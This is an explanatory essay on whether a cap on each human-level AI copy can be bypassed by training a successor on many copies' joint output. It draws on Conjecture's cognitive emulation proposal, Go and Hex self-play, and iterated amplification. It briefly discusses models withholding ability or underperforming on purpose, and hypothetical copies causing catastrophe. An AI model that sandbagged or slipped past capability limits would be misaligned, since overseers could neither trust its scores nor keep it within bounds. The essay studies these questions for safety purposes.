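# Training a stronger model on the joint output of many human-level copies, and whether capping each copy can prevent it

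## What is a cap on each copy, and how could the copies' joint output get past it?

A per-copy cap limits what one running copy of an AI model can do alone within a stated budget of time and computation. Some proposals for building AI safely set this cap near human ability, reasoning that people have long practice employing, supervising and restraining minds about as capable as their own. But a developer can run many copies at once, and copies working together may produce better work than one could alone. If the developer then trains a new model on that work, the new model may be able to do alone what the copies did together, even if every copy stays under its cap.

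### Models, copies and distillation

The models are neural networks. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), Connor Leahy, who was chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture until 2026, according to the Modern CTO Podcast, described a network as a list of billions of numbers and said engineers grow it more than they write it. A training program gives the network an input, such as the first half of a sentence, compares the output with the desired one, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. After a huge number of these steps, the network can continue sentences it never saw. Developers also train networks with rewards. The network attempts a task and receives a score, and the program makes the choices behind a high score more likely next time. Both methods produce a file of numbers,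 the model's weights.

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model. Each running process is a copy (or instance), and thousands of copies can run the same weights at once. Their answers can differ because a language model usually picks its words partly by chance and because each copy may get different instructions, tools and notes. But the copies share whatever is in the weights, including blind spots. Running a copy doesn't change the weights. A copy can keep notes, but the model itself improves only when somebody trains it again.

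Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another model or system, the teacher. The teacher can be a collective, meaning many copies plus the rules they use to divide work, vote, criticise or pass on results. The training data may include only the question and the collective's final answer, perhaps with a cleaned-up chain of reasoning, and leave out the failed attempts and outvoted answers. A collective's successor is a new or retrained model that results from its work.

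If each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.6, the majority answer of 101 independent copies is right about 98% of the time. A student model that learns to give the majority's answer directly reaches the same 98% with a single reply. But voting lowers accuracy on questions that each copy is more likely to get wrong than right. If each copy is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

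### The cognitive emulation proposal

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, a February 2023 post, makes a proposal that relies on a human-level bound. Its goal is to build "predictably boundable systems", which Conjecture considers a much simpler target than an aligned artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do every kind of intellectual work and whose aims match those of its makers). The systems, called CoEms, would emulate the steps of human thought but not the neurons. The underlying code could take any form, as long as each part does what human reasoning would do and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. Conjecture wants programs that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

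Conjecture objects that developers now gain new abilities by adding computation that nobody understands, which it calls Magic. Most of modern machine learning is Magic and so, Conjecture concedes in a footnote, is a good deal of human intuition. CoEms would still contain some, but their designers would keep the amount small and track where it sits, much as programmers using Rust must mark the code that lacks the language's usual memory guarantees. This tracking is meant to let builders limit the system's abilities, because if they know how each ability arises, they can predict what the whole system can do and stop before it begins to surprise them. People who trust an uploaded human brain, an older idea, trust the process that made it while the upload remains a black box, whereas a CoEm is supposed to be understandable itself.

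Conjecture chose the human range because laws and institutions tacitly assume participants with human limits. Its litmus test for a CoEm is therefore whether the system can replace the humans in any scheme that involves them without breaking the scheme or drastically altering its behaviour. The finished systems would then work on hard problems, including the alignment of much stronger AI.

The test also applies to an AI laboratory, which is a scheme that involves humans and produces stronger models. If CoEms can replace the laboratory's staff without changing what it does, the laboratory will keep producing stronger models. Conjecture does not draw this awkward conclusion.

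Conjecture hedged the proposal. It withheld the technical details because it believed that competitors were racing towards the most powerful systems possible, and it did not claim that human cognition would stay safe through 100,000 years of recursive self-improvement (a system repeatedly improving its own design). The main text has CoEms limiting systems to the human range, but a footnote changes this to allowing *the user* to limit them. The post therefore seems to promise only that nobody will leave the human range by accident, which does not rule out a user deliberately training a successor.

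### A thousand copies at a thousand times human speed

A commenter asked what anyone would do with such a system once it existed. An employer can already get one human-level worker at human speed by hiring a person. Getting more than that means running, say, a thousand copies at a thousand times normal speed. The commenter argued that this is a completely different AI system with its own optimisation pressures, so someone would have to align the system as a whole.

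A thousand copies working at a thousand times human speed do a million person-days of work every day, or about 2,700 person-years, if the work divides cleanly. Often it doesn't, and extra copies add little to a proof whose tenth step depends on the ninth. Speed still helps with such a proof, because a single copy at that speed fits almost three years of thought into one day. Number and speed are therefore separate ways to exceed the human range, and a single copy can do it through speed alone.

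Defining "human-level" leaves a similar gap. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* (Orpheus16 and NicholasKees, 2023) reports a fellow discussant's view that humans and advanced AIs can in principle carry out the same computations, so a claim about capability has to be about what is feasible in finite time with a low enough error rate. A reader asked whether a system that writes long texts in seconds, around the clock, is still within the range of human capabilities. That question has no answer until somebody sets a budget, so a per-copy cap has to include one. Orpheus16 and NicholasKees also doubted that understanding a system's present abilities would reveal its future ones, because a complete account of a two-year-old's brain would not necessarily predict what the same brain can do at thirty.

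He thought human-level copies could be dangerous in large numbers. On Clearer Thinking, he imagined a thousand copies of a system as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, working at ten times human speed and with no conscience. He guessed that they could probably destroy the world, or at least start a world war.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a restatement from July, partly answers the commenter's objection. The list of things to avoid now includes "autonomous agents or swarms" as well as uncapped scaling, and Conjecture proposes a library of human-level components with a human in the loop instead. Conjecture also rules out training a system end to end by unsupervised optimisation, which would exclude many ways of making a successor. These restrictions on how people assemble and train systems are stronger than a cap on each copy, but another developer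 who obtained the components' output would not have to follow them.

The commenter was worried about the group while it runs. Training a successor adds another problem, because the developer can shut the group down and still train on the record of what it did. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his weblog, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that this is much of the point of o1, a model that OpenAI built to reason at length before answering. When a long session eventually reaches the right answer, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. The mechanism is the same for teams of copies, although Gwern was writing more about long searches and was interpreting OpenAI's strategy from the outside.

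### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the argument that a per-copy cap can fail runs as follows.

1. On some tasks that matter, a collective of capped copies does better than one copy can within the budget that defines the cap.
2. Somebody can record the collective's work in a form that is usable for training.
3. A student can learn to do work of that quality alone, within one copy's budget.
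4. The student has room to improve: nothing about its size, its knowledge or its earlier training holds it at the old level.
5. Copies of the successor can form a new collective, and the round can begin again.

The first four are enough to break the cap once, if the improvement is large enough. The fifth determines whether the excess stays modest or keeps growing. Some of the five are much better supported than others, and different evidence bears on each.

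The premise that a collective beats one copy is the easiest to test. An experimenter holds the weights fixed, varies only the number of copies and the rules they follow, and compares scores. Contest results are seldom this controlled. Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher on the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest, where OpenAI's entry solved all twelve problems and the best human team solved eleven. The entry was an ensemble, but GPT-5 produced eleven of the answers, and the twelfth came from a different, experimental model on its ninth submission. The second model and the repeated submissions to the contest's judge could explain the result even if running many copies of the same model gave no advantage. Controlled comparisons would cast doubt on the premise if they found that copies mostly repeat one another's mistakes on the tasks people worry about.

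Text and code are very easy to record, so the important question is whether the record contains anything that the copies' weights did not. Gwern points out in *AI Cannibalism* that a random output of an old model may on average be useless to a later one, while an output that a human selected from 1,024 samples carries extra information, though less than 10 bits. (Ten bits is ten yes-or-no decisions, enough to single out one item among 1,024.) This small gain per example comes entirely from the selection. A developer can collect many examples, but if the selector, human or automated, can't tell good work from bad, the student will learn very little that is new from the record.

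To find out whether a student can learn to work at the collective's level, one has to test it alone, on one copy's budget, with problems the collective never worked on, because it could have memorised the answers to the old ones. Good results on the new problems would confirm the premise. The premise would fail for tasks where the student learns the style of the answers but not the ability to solve the problems, or where there is no short cut and the student needs as many steps as the whole collective did.

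Experimenters can see whether there is room to improve by training students of several sizes on the same record. If a student the size of one copy stalls while a larger one keeps gaining, then size was the obstacle, and the cap holds only until someone trains a larger student.

Repeated improvement needs the most evidence, because success in one round is only weak evidence of success in the fifth. It would be useful to score the model after every round on a test that the copies neither wrote nor marked. Steady gains would support the premise, while gains that shrink to nothing or errors that accumulate across rounds would count against it.

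The copies might also work as researchers, designing a better network or training method. They would then only have to record a design that works, and the successor wouldn't have to imitate anyone, because its ability would come from the new training run.

### A successor only has to match the collective

Even if a model could never outperform its teacher, a successor trained on the copies' joint output could break the cap, because its teacher is the collective and the cap applies to one copy. One copy scores *s* within its budget, the collective scores a higher *S*, and the cap is set at some level *c* between the two. A successor breaks the cap if it scores above *c* on one copy's budget, even if it scores below *S*. In the voting example, where the vote was correct 98% of the time, a successor that answers correctly 80% of the time would break a 70% cap. Setting the cap far above *s* to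 leave a margin doesn't obviously help, since that only permits more capable copies.

Going past *S* is a stronger result and needs something more, such as a student that generalises better than its teachers, or a second round in which copies of the successor work together. Whether that happens greatly affects how far the process can go, but it is not relevant to whether a cap on each copy can hold.

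Even if the collective was acceptable, a successor that merely equals it raises two problems. First, an ability that used to take a thousand copies now takes one, so the hardware that ran one collective can run a thousand such successors. Second, the successor is harder to oversee. A supervisor can at least read the messages the copies pass and count their votes, but the successor absorbs the result into its weights, where it becomes what Conjecture calls Magic.

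### Where a cap could come from

So far "cap" has meant only that a copy scores no higher than some level, which could happen for at least three quite different reasons.

A capped model may lack knowledge because the developer kept certain texts out of its training data or trained it for one narrow kind of work. Such a model fails no matter how one phrases the request, and its copies together get further only if they can work out the missing knowledge or look it up.

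A copy may also be too small, or have too little computation for each answer. It has seen the relevant material, but it cannot keep track of enough of a long problem in the steps available to it. More copies may help by each working on a piece of the problem. The successor's abilities then depend on whether the developer gives it the same size and computation per answer, and on how far training can compress the copies' work.

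Alternatively, the copy may have the ability but withhold it, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain tasks or to perform below its best. Its score then reflects the model's behaviour and understates what its weights can support. A successor trained on the copies' output may or may not also learn to withhold.

A single system can combine all three, and outsiders may find them hard to tell apart because each produces the same low score on a test. They may respond differently when somebody trains a new model on the copies' joint output. The February post does not make clear which of them would hold a CoEm at human level. In the July version, Conjecture would train language models for specific, predictable tasks and use them sparingly, which suggests that the limits would be mainly missing knowledge and size.

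## How did Go and Hex programs become stronger by learning from their own search?

Board games are the clearest demonstration that a model can learn to do alone what many calls to the same model did together. A modern Go or Hex program contains a neural network that can pick a move from a single evaluation of the board. It also contains a search, which runs the network on thousands of possible continuations and combines the results into a better move. In 2017 two groups independently trained the network to predict the search's move, put the improved network back into the search, and repeated the cycle. A single evaluation corresponds to the capped copy, the search to the collective, and the retrained network to the successor. The comparison is loose in one respect, because the calls don't exchange messages or divide up work. Each call evaluates one position, and ordinary code selects the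 positions and combines the results.

### Expert iteration in Hex

Hex is a game on a grid of hexagons. One player tries to connect the top and bottom edges with a chain of stones, and the other tries to connect the left and right edges. Anthony, Tian and Barber, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, worked on a 9×9 board. They called the network the apprentice, the search the expert, and the whole procedure expert iteration. One round goes like this:

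1. The current apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records which moves came out best.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's results.
4. The programmers build a new expert around the new apprentice, and the next round starts.

In these experiments, the expert is a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by running 10,000 simulations per move. Each simulation follows moves that have done well or have had few visits, adds a new position at the end of the path, estimates who is winning there, and passes the estimate back up the path. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. The simplest version uses no network and gets its estimate by finishing the game with random moves.

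Anthony and colleagues first tested imitation by itself, with this plain search as the teacher. They trained one network to predict the move that the search chose and another to predict the share of visits that each move received. The two networks failed to predict the search's move about equally often (47.0% and 47.7% of the time), but the one trained on visit shares was stronger by 50 points of Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Visit shares show when two moves were nearly equally good, so the network can confuse those moves with little harm and be accurate where the choice matters. After three more batches of 100,000 positions, the network, using one evaluation per move, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, which used 10,000 simulations per move.

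That result was not guaranteed. Anthony and colleagues cite an earlier attempt on Atari video games in which the network still played much worse than the search, even after training on 800,000 of the search's moves.

The trained network then guided the search, which beat the plain version in 97% of games. Extra computation can't explain much of this. Using the network halved the search's speed, but doubling the plain search's simulations produced a win rate of only 56%.

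The networks improved with every further iteration, and later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in the same run. This is the paper's most important result for a per-copy cap. If the cap had been set at the level of an early expert, a later network would have exceeded it with a single evaluation, even though no apprentice ever had a better teacher than the search available at that point in the run. The final expert beat MoHex 1.0, the most recent Olympiad champion whose code was public, winning 75.3% of games with equal numbers of simulations and 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many.

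According to Anthony and colleagues, how fast the loop improves play depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how close the next apprentice gets to the expert. The loop stalls if the expert is no better than the apprentice or if the next apprentice fails to learn from the expert.

### One round of AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero applied the same idea to Go, in which two players place stones on a 19×19 board to surround territory. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned only from games against itself.

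Its network reads the board and outputs two things. The first is a probability for every move, called the prior and written *p*. The second is a value *v* between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). The search uses 1,600 simulations per move during training, about 0.4 seconds' worth. At every step of a simulation, the program takes the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value that the search has found beyond that move so far. *U* is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried:

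*U* = *c*ₚᵤ꜀ₜ × *p* × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

The constant *c*ₚᵤ꜀ₜ determines how much exploring the search does. Here it is 1.

Suppose a position has only three sensible moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. After 100 simulations, the visit counts are 60, 30 and 10, in proportion to the priors, so the bonuses are almost equal (0.098, 0.097 and 0.091). The search has now found a strong follow-up to B, and the average values are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.00. Adding each move's bonus to its average value gives about 0.20, 0.30 and 0.09, so the next simulation goes to B. As long as B's average stays high, most of the remaining simulations go there too. The search might finish as follows:

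| Move | Prior before search | Average value found | Visits out of 1,600 | New training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 224 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1,360 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.00 | 16 | 0.01 |

The target, written π, is each move's share of the visits. (This holds for the first 30 moves of a training game. After that the program always plays the most-visited move.) The program stores the position, π and, once the game is over, the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce this loss:

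*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − πᵀ log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. If the network gave the position *v* = 0.1 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. If the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.1)² = 1.21.

The second term penalises a prior that differs from the search's visit shares. The notation πᵀ log *p* means multiplying each move's target by the logarithm of its prior and adding up the results. In the example, the term starts at 1.12 and would fall to its minimum, 0.46, if the network gave A, B and C the probabilities 0.14, 0.85 and 0.01 without any search. Training the network to do this is the distillation step. The third term adds up the squares of all the weights and multiplies the sum by a constant, 0.0001, which discourages the network from memorising its training positions.

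A single adjustment moves the prior only part of the way toward its target, and the network has to fit millions of other positions at the same time. Suppose that after the round the network gives B a prior of 0.70. The next search from a similar position simulates B's continuations from the start, so it can examine replies that the old search never reached. Its visit shares are then a better training target than the previous search's.

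As a safeguard, AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network before using it to generate training games. The new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one, with both using search. An appendix to *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) compares the two programs and reports that the Hex training loop had no such test. It also puts AlphaGo Zero's training computation at about 100,000 times that of the Hex experiments.

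### How much of the search ended up in the network

The first AlphaGo Zero run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games of self-play. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 in a match. For a second run, Silver and colleagues doubled the number of processing blocks in the network and trained it from scratch for about 40 days, on 29 million games. They then rated the resulting program in a tournament at five seconds per move.

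| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (also trained on human games) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The network without search is rated 2,130 Elo points below the same network with search. If the Elo formula held over so wide a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. Distillation therefore failed to transfer most of the final search's advantage to the network. The gap somewhat overstates the loss, though, because the network learned only from searches of 1,600 simulations, while five seconds of search allow roughly 20,000 at the training speed.

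The other comparison is between AlphaGo Zero's trained network and its starting point, when its weights and moves were random. By the end of training, a single evaluation of the network, without looking any moves ahead, played at almost the same rating as AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors. This test is less clean than the one in Hex, because AlphaGo Fan was a different program with a different network, and the published learning curves show AlphaGo Zero with its search switched on. The round-by-round evidence that the network alone kept improving comes from Hex.

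The two results are compatible because each improvement in the network also improved the search it learned from. The network could therefore get stronger in every round and still end up far weaker than the search built on it.

In the 2017 ratings, AlphaGo Zero's network alone was almost 700 points below AlphaGo Lee and would have won about one game in fifty against it. These ratings don't support a claim that the roboticist Eric Jang, who had spent part of a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo, made in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026). He said that over time the raw network takes over all the work that a large bank of processors did in the match against Lee Sedol. He may well be right about more recent Go programs.

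*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), by Andy Jones, also used Hex to measure how training and search substitute for each other. Jones found a simple relationship by which more of one makes up for less of the other. This surprised him, because he had thought that improving play through search took much less computation than improving it through training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. Moving an ability from the search into the weights therefore takes a lot of computation, but the developer only has to do it once, and every later copy has the ability.

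Further gains also require more and more computation. According to the summary in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the Elo of Jones's programs rose with the logarithm of training computation, so each equal gain in Elo requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. Neumann and Gros, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), point out that AlphaGo Zero improved very little late in training, and they suspect that its network was too small. If the pattern they found in Connect Four and Pentago also holds for Go, which they leave open, a network up to a hundred times larger would have reached a higher rating in the same training time. The slowdown would then be due to the size of this network, and the same method could produce stronger programs.

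Some skills may also be hard to compress into a single evaluation. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of human opening theory and then came to prefer previously unknown variations, but it learned ladders surprisingly late. A ladder is a forced capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, and human beginners learn it in their first lessons. Silver and colleagues don't explain the delay. It may have happened because following a ladder takes many steps in strict order, which a single evaluation can't easily shorten.

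### Exact rules, a certain score and cheap games

Several features of Go made the loop easier to run. The rules determine every legal move and the exact board after any sequence of moves, so the program could work out future positions without error. A finished game has a definite winner. A move took 0.4 seconds, so the program could play millions of games. Because the two opponents have the same goal, one network could play both sides and always had an opponent of its own strength.

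Even in Go, getting a certain score required choosing suitable rules. Human players usually stop once the outcome is clear to both and then agree on who owns each part of the board. A program can't rely on agreement, so AlphaGo Zero trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which settle the score of any final board mechanically.

The score matters because search does not necessarily improve on the network. Jang gives an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast. If the programs resign as soon as they fall behind, the training games contain few finished boards, and the network gets worse at evaluating late positions. The search passes these bad estimates back up the tree and recommends worse moves than the network would have picked without it. Training on those moves would make the next network worse. Jang suggests forbidding resignation in, say, a tenth of the games, so that real results keep correcting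 the value estimates. AlphaGo Zero's training did turn off resignation in a tenth of games, to check that the program was not resigning games it could have won.

Search also gave the network more to learn from in each game than the win or loss alone. Jang imagines two equally good players who play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 of them because of a single better move. A program that imitates the winner has to find that one useful move among thousands of uninformative ones. Search supplies a target for every move, including those in lost games. Results in Hex support this, since expert iteration learned faster and reached a higher level than a method that rewarded the network for winning.

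Most open-ended work has none of these advantages in full. Nobody can list the legal next steps in a research project or compute how a regulator will respond to a proposal, and one attempt may take months. Visit counts aren't useful either because, as Jang notes, a language model will almost never produce the same train of thought twice. He doesn't rule out some other kind of look-ahead working for language, and he thinks mathematics suits it better than business negotiation does. Programming and formal proof fall between games and open-ended work, since a computer can easily run tests or check a proof, and developers already train language models with these checks.

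The certain score is probably the hardest of the missing conditions to replace. Voting or dividing up a task could stand in for tree search, and a developer with enough money can pay for slower attempts. But many real tasks have goals that nobody can specify precisely. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from this problem and proposes a close relative of expert iteration. If a group of copies misjudges which research plans are good, its misjudgements go into the training data along with its insights, with no equivalent of Go's final score to tell them apart.

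## Could the same loop work with human-level copies and no score to check against?

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed iterated amplification, a version of the loop in which a person replaces the final score used in Go. A human works on a question with the help of several copies of a model, the model learns to give the group's answer alone, and copies of the improved model help the human with harder questions. Christiano meant this as a way to build very capable systems safely, so he wants a single copy to become more capable, which a per-copy cap forbids. The method can work only if the human and the copies together answer better than one copy does, and there is no final score to show whether they do.

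### One question, two rounds of training

Christiano and colleagues call the human H and the model X. Amplify(H, X) is the group that H forms with several copies of X. H receives a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help. A copy of X answers it, H reads the answer and asks another, and after a few of these exchanges H answers the original question. The program stores the original question and H's final answer as a pair. Training then adjusts X to give the same answer by itself, and the adjusted X replaces the old one in the group.

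One of their test problems can be pictured as 64 numbered lockers. Each holds a slip with a locker number on it, and no two slips show the same number. The task is to start at locker 5, follow eight slips, and name the locker reached. X can read all 64 slips at once. H can open only one locker at a time, but knows that following eight slips is the same as following four and then another four. In this example, the trail from locker 5 runs through 12, 40, 3, 27, 9, 61 and 18 to 33.

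At first X answers at random, so H has to manage by opening lockers. That is enough for questions about two slips. H opens locker 5, then locker 12, and writes 40. X trains on many answers of this kind until it can do two slips unaided. Then the two rounds begin:

1. H gets a question about four slips from locker 5. One copy of X answers that two slips lead to locker 40. Another copy answers that two slips from locker 40 lead to 27, and H writes 27. After training on many such answers, X can do four slips alone.
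2. H gets the question about eight slips. A copy of the new X answers that four slips lead to locker 27, another answers that four slips from there lead to 33, and H writes 33. After more training, X gives 33 straight away.

The full breakdown of the eight-slip question is two questions about four slips each, which then split into four questions about two slips each. H never works through both levels, because by the second round the copies can already answer four-slip questions. Three more rounds would bring X to 64 slips. A team whose copies stayed at two slips would need 32 correct answers in a row to handle 64.

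According to Christiano and colleagues, if all goes well, the final X approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. Splitting the problem only serves to produce training data, so X may find a quicker method than the team's, one that treats the problem as a whole.

In the actual procedure, the group produces answers and X learns from them continuously, rather than in separate rounds. Because paying a person to take part in millions of these exchanges would be too expensive, the procedure also uses a second model, H′. It learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers, then stands in for H when the group generates training data for X. H must still supply some new examples throughout, because X's answers change as it improves and H′ has to predict how H would respond to them.

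### Why Christiano compared it with AlphaGo Zero

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) compares X to the network's first guess at a move, and the group of copies to the tree search that improves on that guess. In both systems, the model trains towards a target that gets better as the model improves.

Christiano was interested in the comparison because ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures what people care about. In AlphaGo Zero's training, the developer instead specifies a procedure that improves a policy and repeats it until the policy stops changing. Christiano didn't want to use tree search for real-world goals, because a powerful search for a slightly wrong goal is dangerous. But he thought a procedure more like "think longer" might make a well-meaning model more capable without changing its intentions.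 Even if repeating the procedure does make the model more capable, its intentions could still change along the way.

A commenter on the post pointed out that somebody wins every game of Go, even if both sides move at random, so the Go program's network always gets some information from outside. A group that answers questions gets nothing comparable. Someone agreed in a reply that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" for this reason and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

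Without an outside score, H has to supply the standard for a good answer, implicitly, through the subquestions H asks and what H does with the answers. For the lockers, this is a matter of arithmetic. Christiano and colleagues also sketch how H would compare two designs for a public transit system by asking copies of X about costs, risks and the needs of different passengers. H would then have to decide how much disruption a faster route is worth, which no calculation settles. Christiano and colleagues hope that X learns these value judgements along with the skill.

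Christiano wants each copy to improve so that the method stays competitive. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a summary that includes his comments, explains that he believes a safe system must do its tasks about as well and as cheaply as any unsafe alternative, or people will use the alternative. In his comments, he hopes that developers would use the method every time they train a system with deep learning. A group of capped copies can't stay competitive for long, because every answer takes the whole group's computation. Christiano also allows for a lesser success, in which the systems fall behind the best available but can still help people in important ways. Conjecture's plan for human-range systems aims at something like this.

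In an exchange with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2018, Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would leave a safe project "almost totally doomed". Running ten copies per answer already takes ten times as much compute as running one, so his scheme needs the distillation step.

The 2020 summary also describes each round as a gain followed by a loss. If one copy has ability *s*, the group reaches *s* + *a*, and a student trained on the group's answers drops back to *s* + *a* − *d*. The round is worth running only if the gain *a* exceeds the loss *d*. If *s* is 50 and the gain is 5, a loss of 3 puts the next copy at 52, but a loss of 6 puts it at 49, below where it started. In Hex and Go, the gain was large because the search was much stronger than the network alone. Nobody knows how large it is for a person and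 a few human-level assistants working on a transit plan.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five problems, each with an exact answer. They wrote a short program to take the place of H.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Times H had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where do *k* slips lead from this locker? | Follow half of them, then the other half | 7,000 |
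| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable, which depends on two others? | Ask for the two values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries matching a pattern with gaps add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many one-way links lead from *x* to *y*? | Ask for the first stop, ask how far *y* is from there, add one | 24,000 |
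| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster that contains *x*? | Ask for a point nearer the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

H could look up single facts, such as the slip in one locker, and these were always correct. H got everything else from X, whose answers nobody graded. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained a network directly on correct answers, which is ordinary supervised learning.

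Iterated amplification solved all five tasks. It needed at most somewhat more training steps than supervised learning, and about twice as much computation per question, because the group has to produce each training answer. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says the goal was only to match supervised learning with less information. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while H had to demonstrate only thousands of splits, because a rule for splitting a problem is much simpler than a method for solving it.

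Errors could have compounded until the method failed. If a copy gets 99% of two-slip questions right and nobody corrects the rest, a chain of 32 such questions comes out right only about 72% of the time. Christiano and colleagues did find losses at each step. X was always less accurate than the group it imitated, and the group was slightly less accurate on each level of difficulty than X was on the level below, because each correct answer from the group depends on several from X. These losses didn't accumulate, because training continued on every level at once. H could answer questions with two or three slips without help from X, so the group's answers to those questions quickly became perfect. X learned them, and the improvement then spread to progressively longer chains.

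Both methods also needed to start with easy problems. They began at size 8, for example with eight lockers, and grew in steps to 64. The size went up each time X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data.

The experiments therefore show that the loop can be stable without an outside score to guide it, but the conditions were very favourable. H's rule for the lockers is correct by construction, so if the copies answer the smaller questions correctly, the final answer must be correct too. In effect, the rule replaces the score. A person who splits up the transit question has no such rule and may leave out the most important consideration, and then even perfect answers to every subquestion will produce a bad plan.

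Christiano and colleagues write that their experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways in which people would do it. They also chose their training questions so that every subquestion was likely to appear among them. In realistic work, somebody would have to predict what kinds of subquestion the group will ask, or X would get no practice at them. X was also a small network that began with random answers. Copies already as able as H might add much less to what H can do.

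The argument that the method will work on harder problems relies on an analogy with human organisations, which often achieve more than any one member could. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of X face fewer obstacles than employees. They have no careers or rivalries to manage, because their training rewards only solving the problem in front of them. They can also work one after another on tasks that are hard to do in parallel. And the group doesn't have to be efficient, because if ten copies together do 10% better than one, their answers are still a useful training signal. This last point is slightly overstated, since a 10% gain is only useful if the student keeps some of it. The student's losses were small in the 2018 experiments, but the questions were short and the answers were only a few symbols long.

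### Would the group outthink one copy?

Yudkowsky didn't believe the loop would work with human-level copies and no score to check against, at least not in a way that would help Christiano. MIRI published his objections interleaved with Christiano's replies, and most of the objections concern what Christiano calls "the decomposability of cognitive work".

The clearest objection is a thought experiment from Yudkowsky. A clever person who knows arithmetic but little other mathematics works for one day before a fresh copy takes over. This person can understand algebra by evening. Yudkowsky asked how any number of such people, passing notes, would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing out the full table of them. He chose this method because no everyday analogy explains it well enough for someone to build anything with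 it. Somebody has to understand calculus first, and nobody in the group has enough time to learn it. He also doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who each had one day would ever get as far as fire or the wheel.

H has a one-day limit because each complete piece of H's work is one training example, and if every example took a month, there would never be enough of them. A per-copy cap has to specify the same kind of time budget.

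Christiano answered that one could run the experiment, but he didn't describe a way to split the invention into one-day pieces. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought other tasks that looked even harder to him might be feasible, and he wanted to find simple ones on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. This is a reasonable reply to an argument from intuition, but it doesn't resolve the objection until somebody gets a result.

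Training between rounds probably doesn't help much in Christiano's scheme, because the same kind of one-day human coordinates every group. Even a perfect X would only reproduce what a huge tree of one-day humans would have answered. A developer who cares only about ability has more freedom. Christiano and colleagues mention that a sophisticated X might take over some of the work of choosing subquestions. If X took over H's whole role and had been trained on a calculus textbook written by earlier copies, it could start its day already knowing calculus. The budget would then limit how far each generation could advance, but the total could keep growing. The earlier copies would still have to write the textbook, though, which Yudkowsky thinks they can't do.

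Yudkowsky also doubted that a model could imitate people well enough. He argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, building a Go program that beats Shusaku, a famous nineteenth-century player, is easier than building one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from Shusaku's own. A model that imitated a person perfectly would therefore have to be cleverer than that person. A weaker model would imitate imperfectly, and the next model would then imitate a group of these imperfect imitations, again imperfectly. Yudkowsky wanted reasons to believe that such a group would still be capable, and that its abilities would survive another round of imperfect imitation.

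Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He expected the imitations to "mess up all over the place", perhaps so often that they wouldn't be competent, and he listed this as another problem for amplification to handle. He mainly wanted their mistakes to make them less able without making them harmful. So the two disagree less about ability than it first seems. They agree that each round of copying loses some ability, and Christiano is betting that the group regains more than that.

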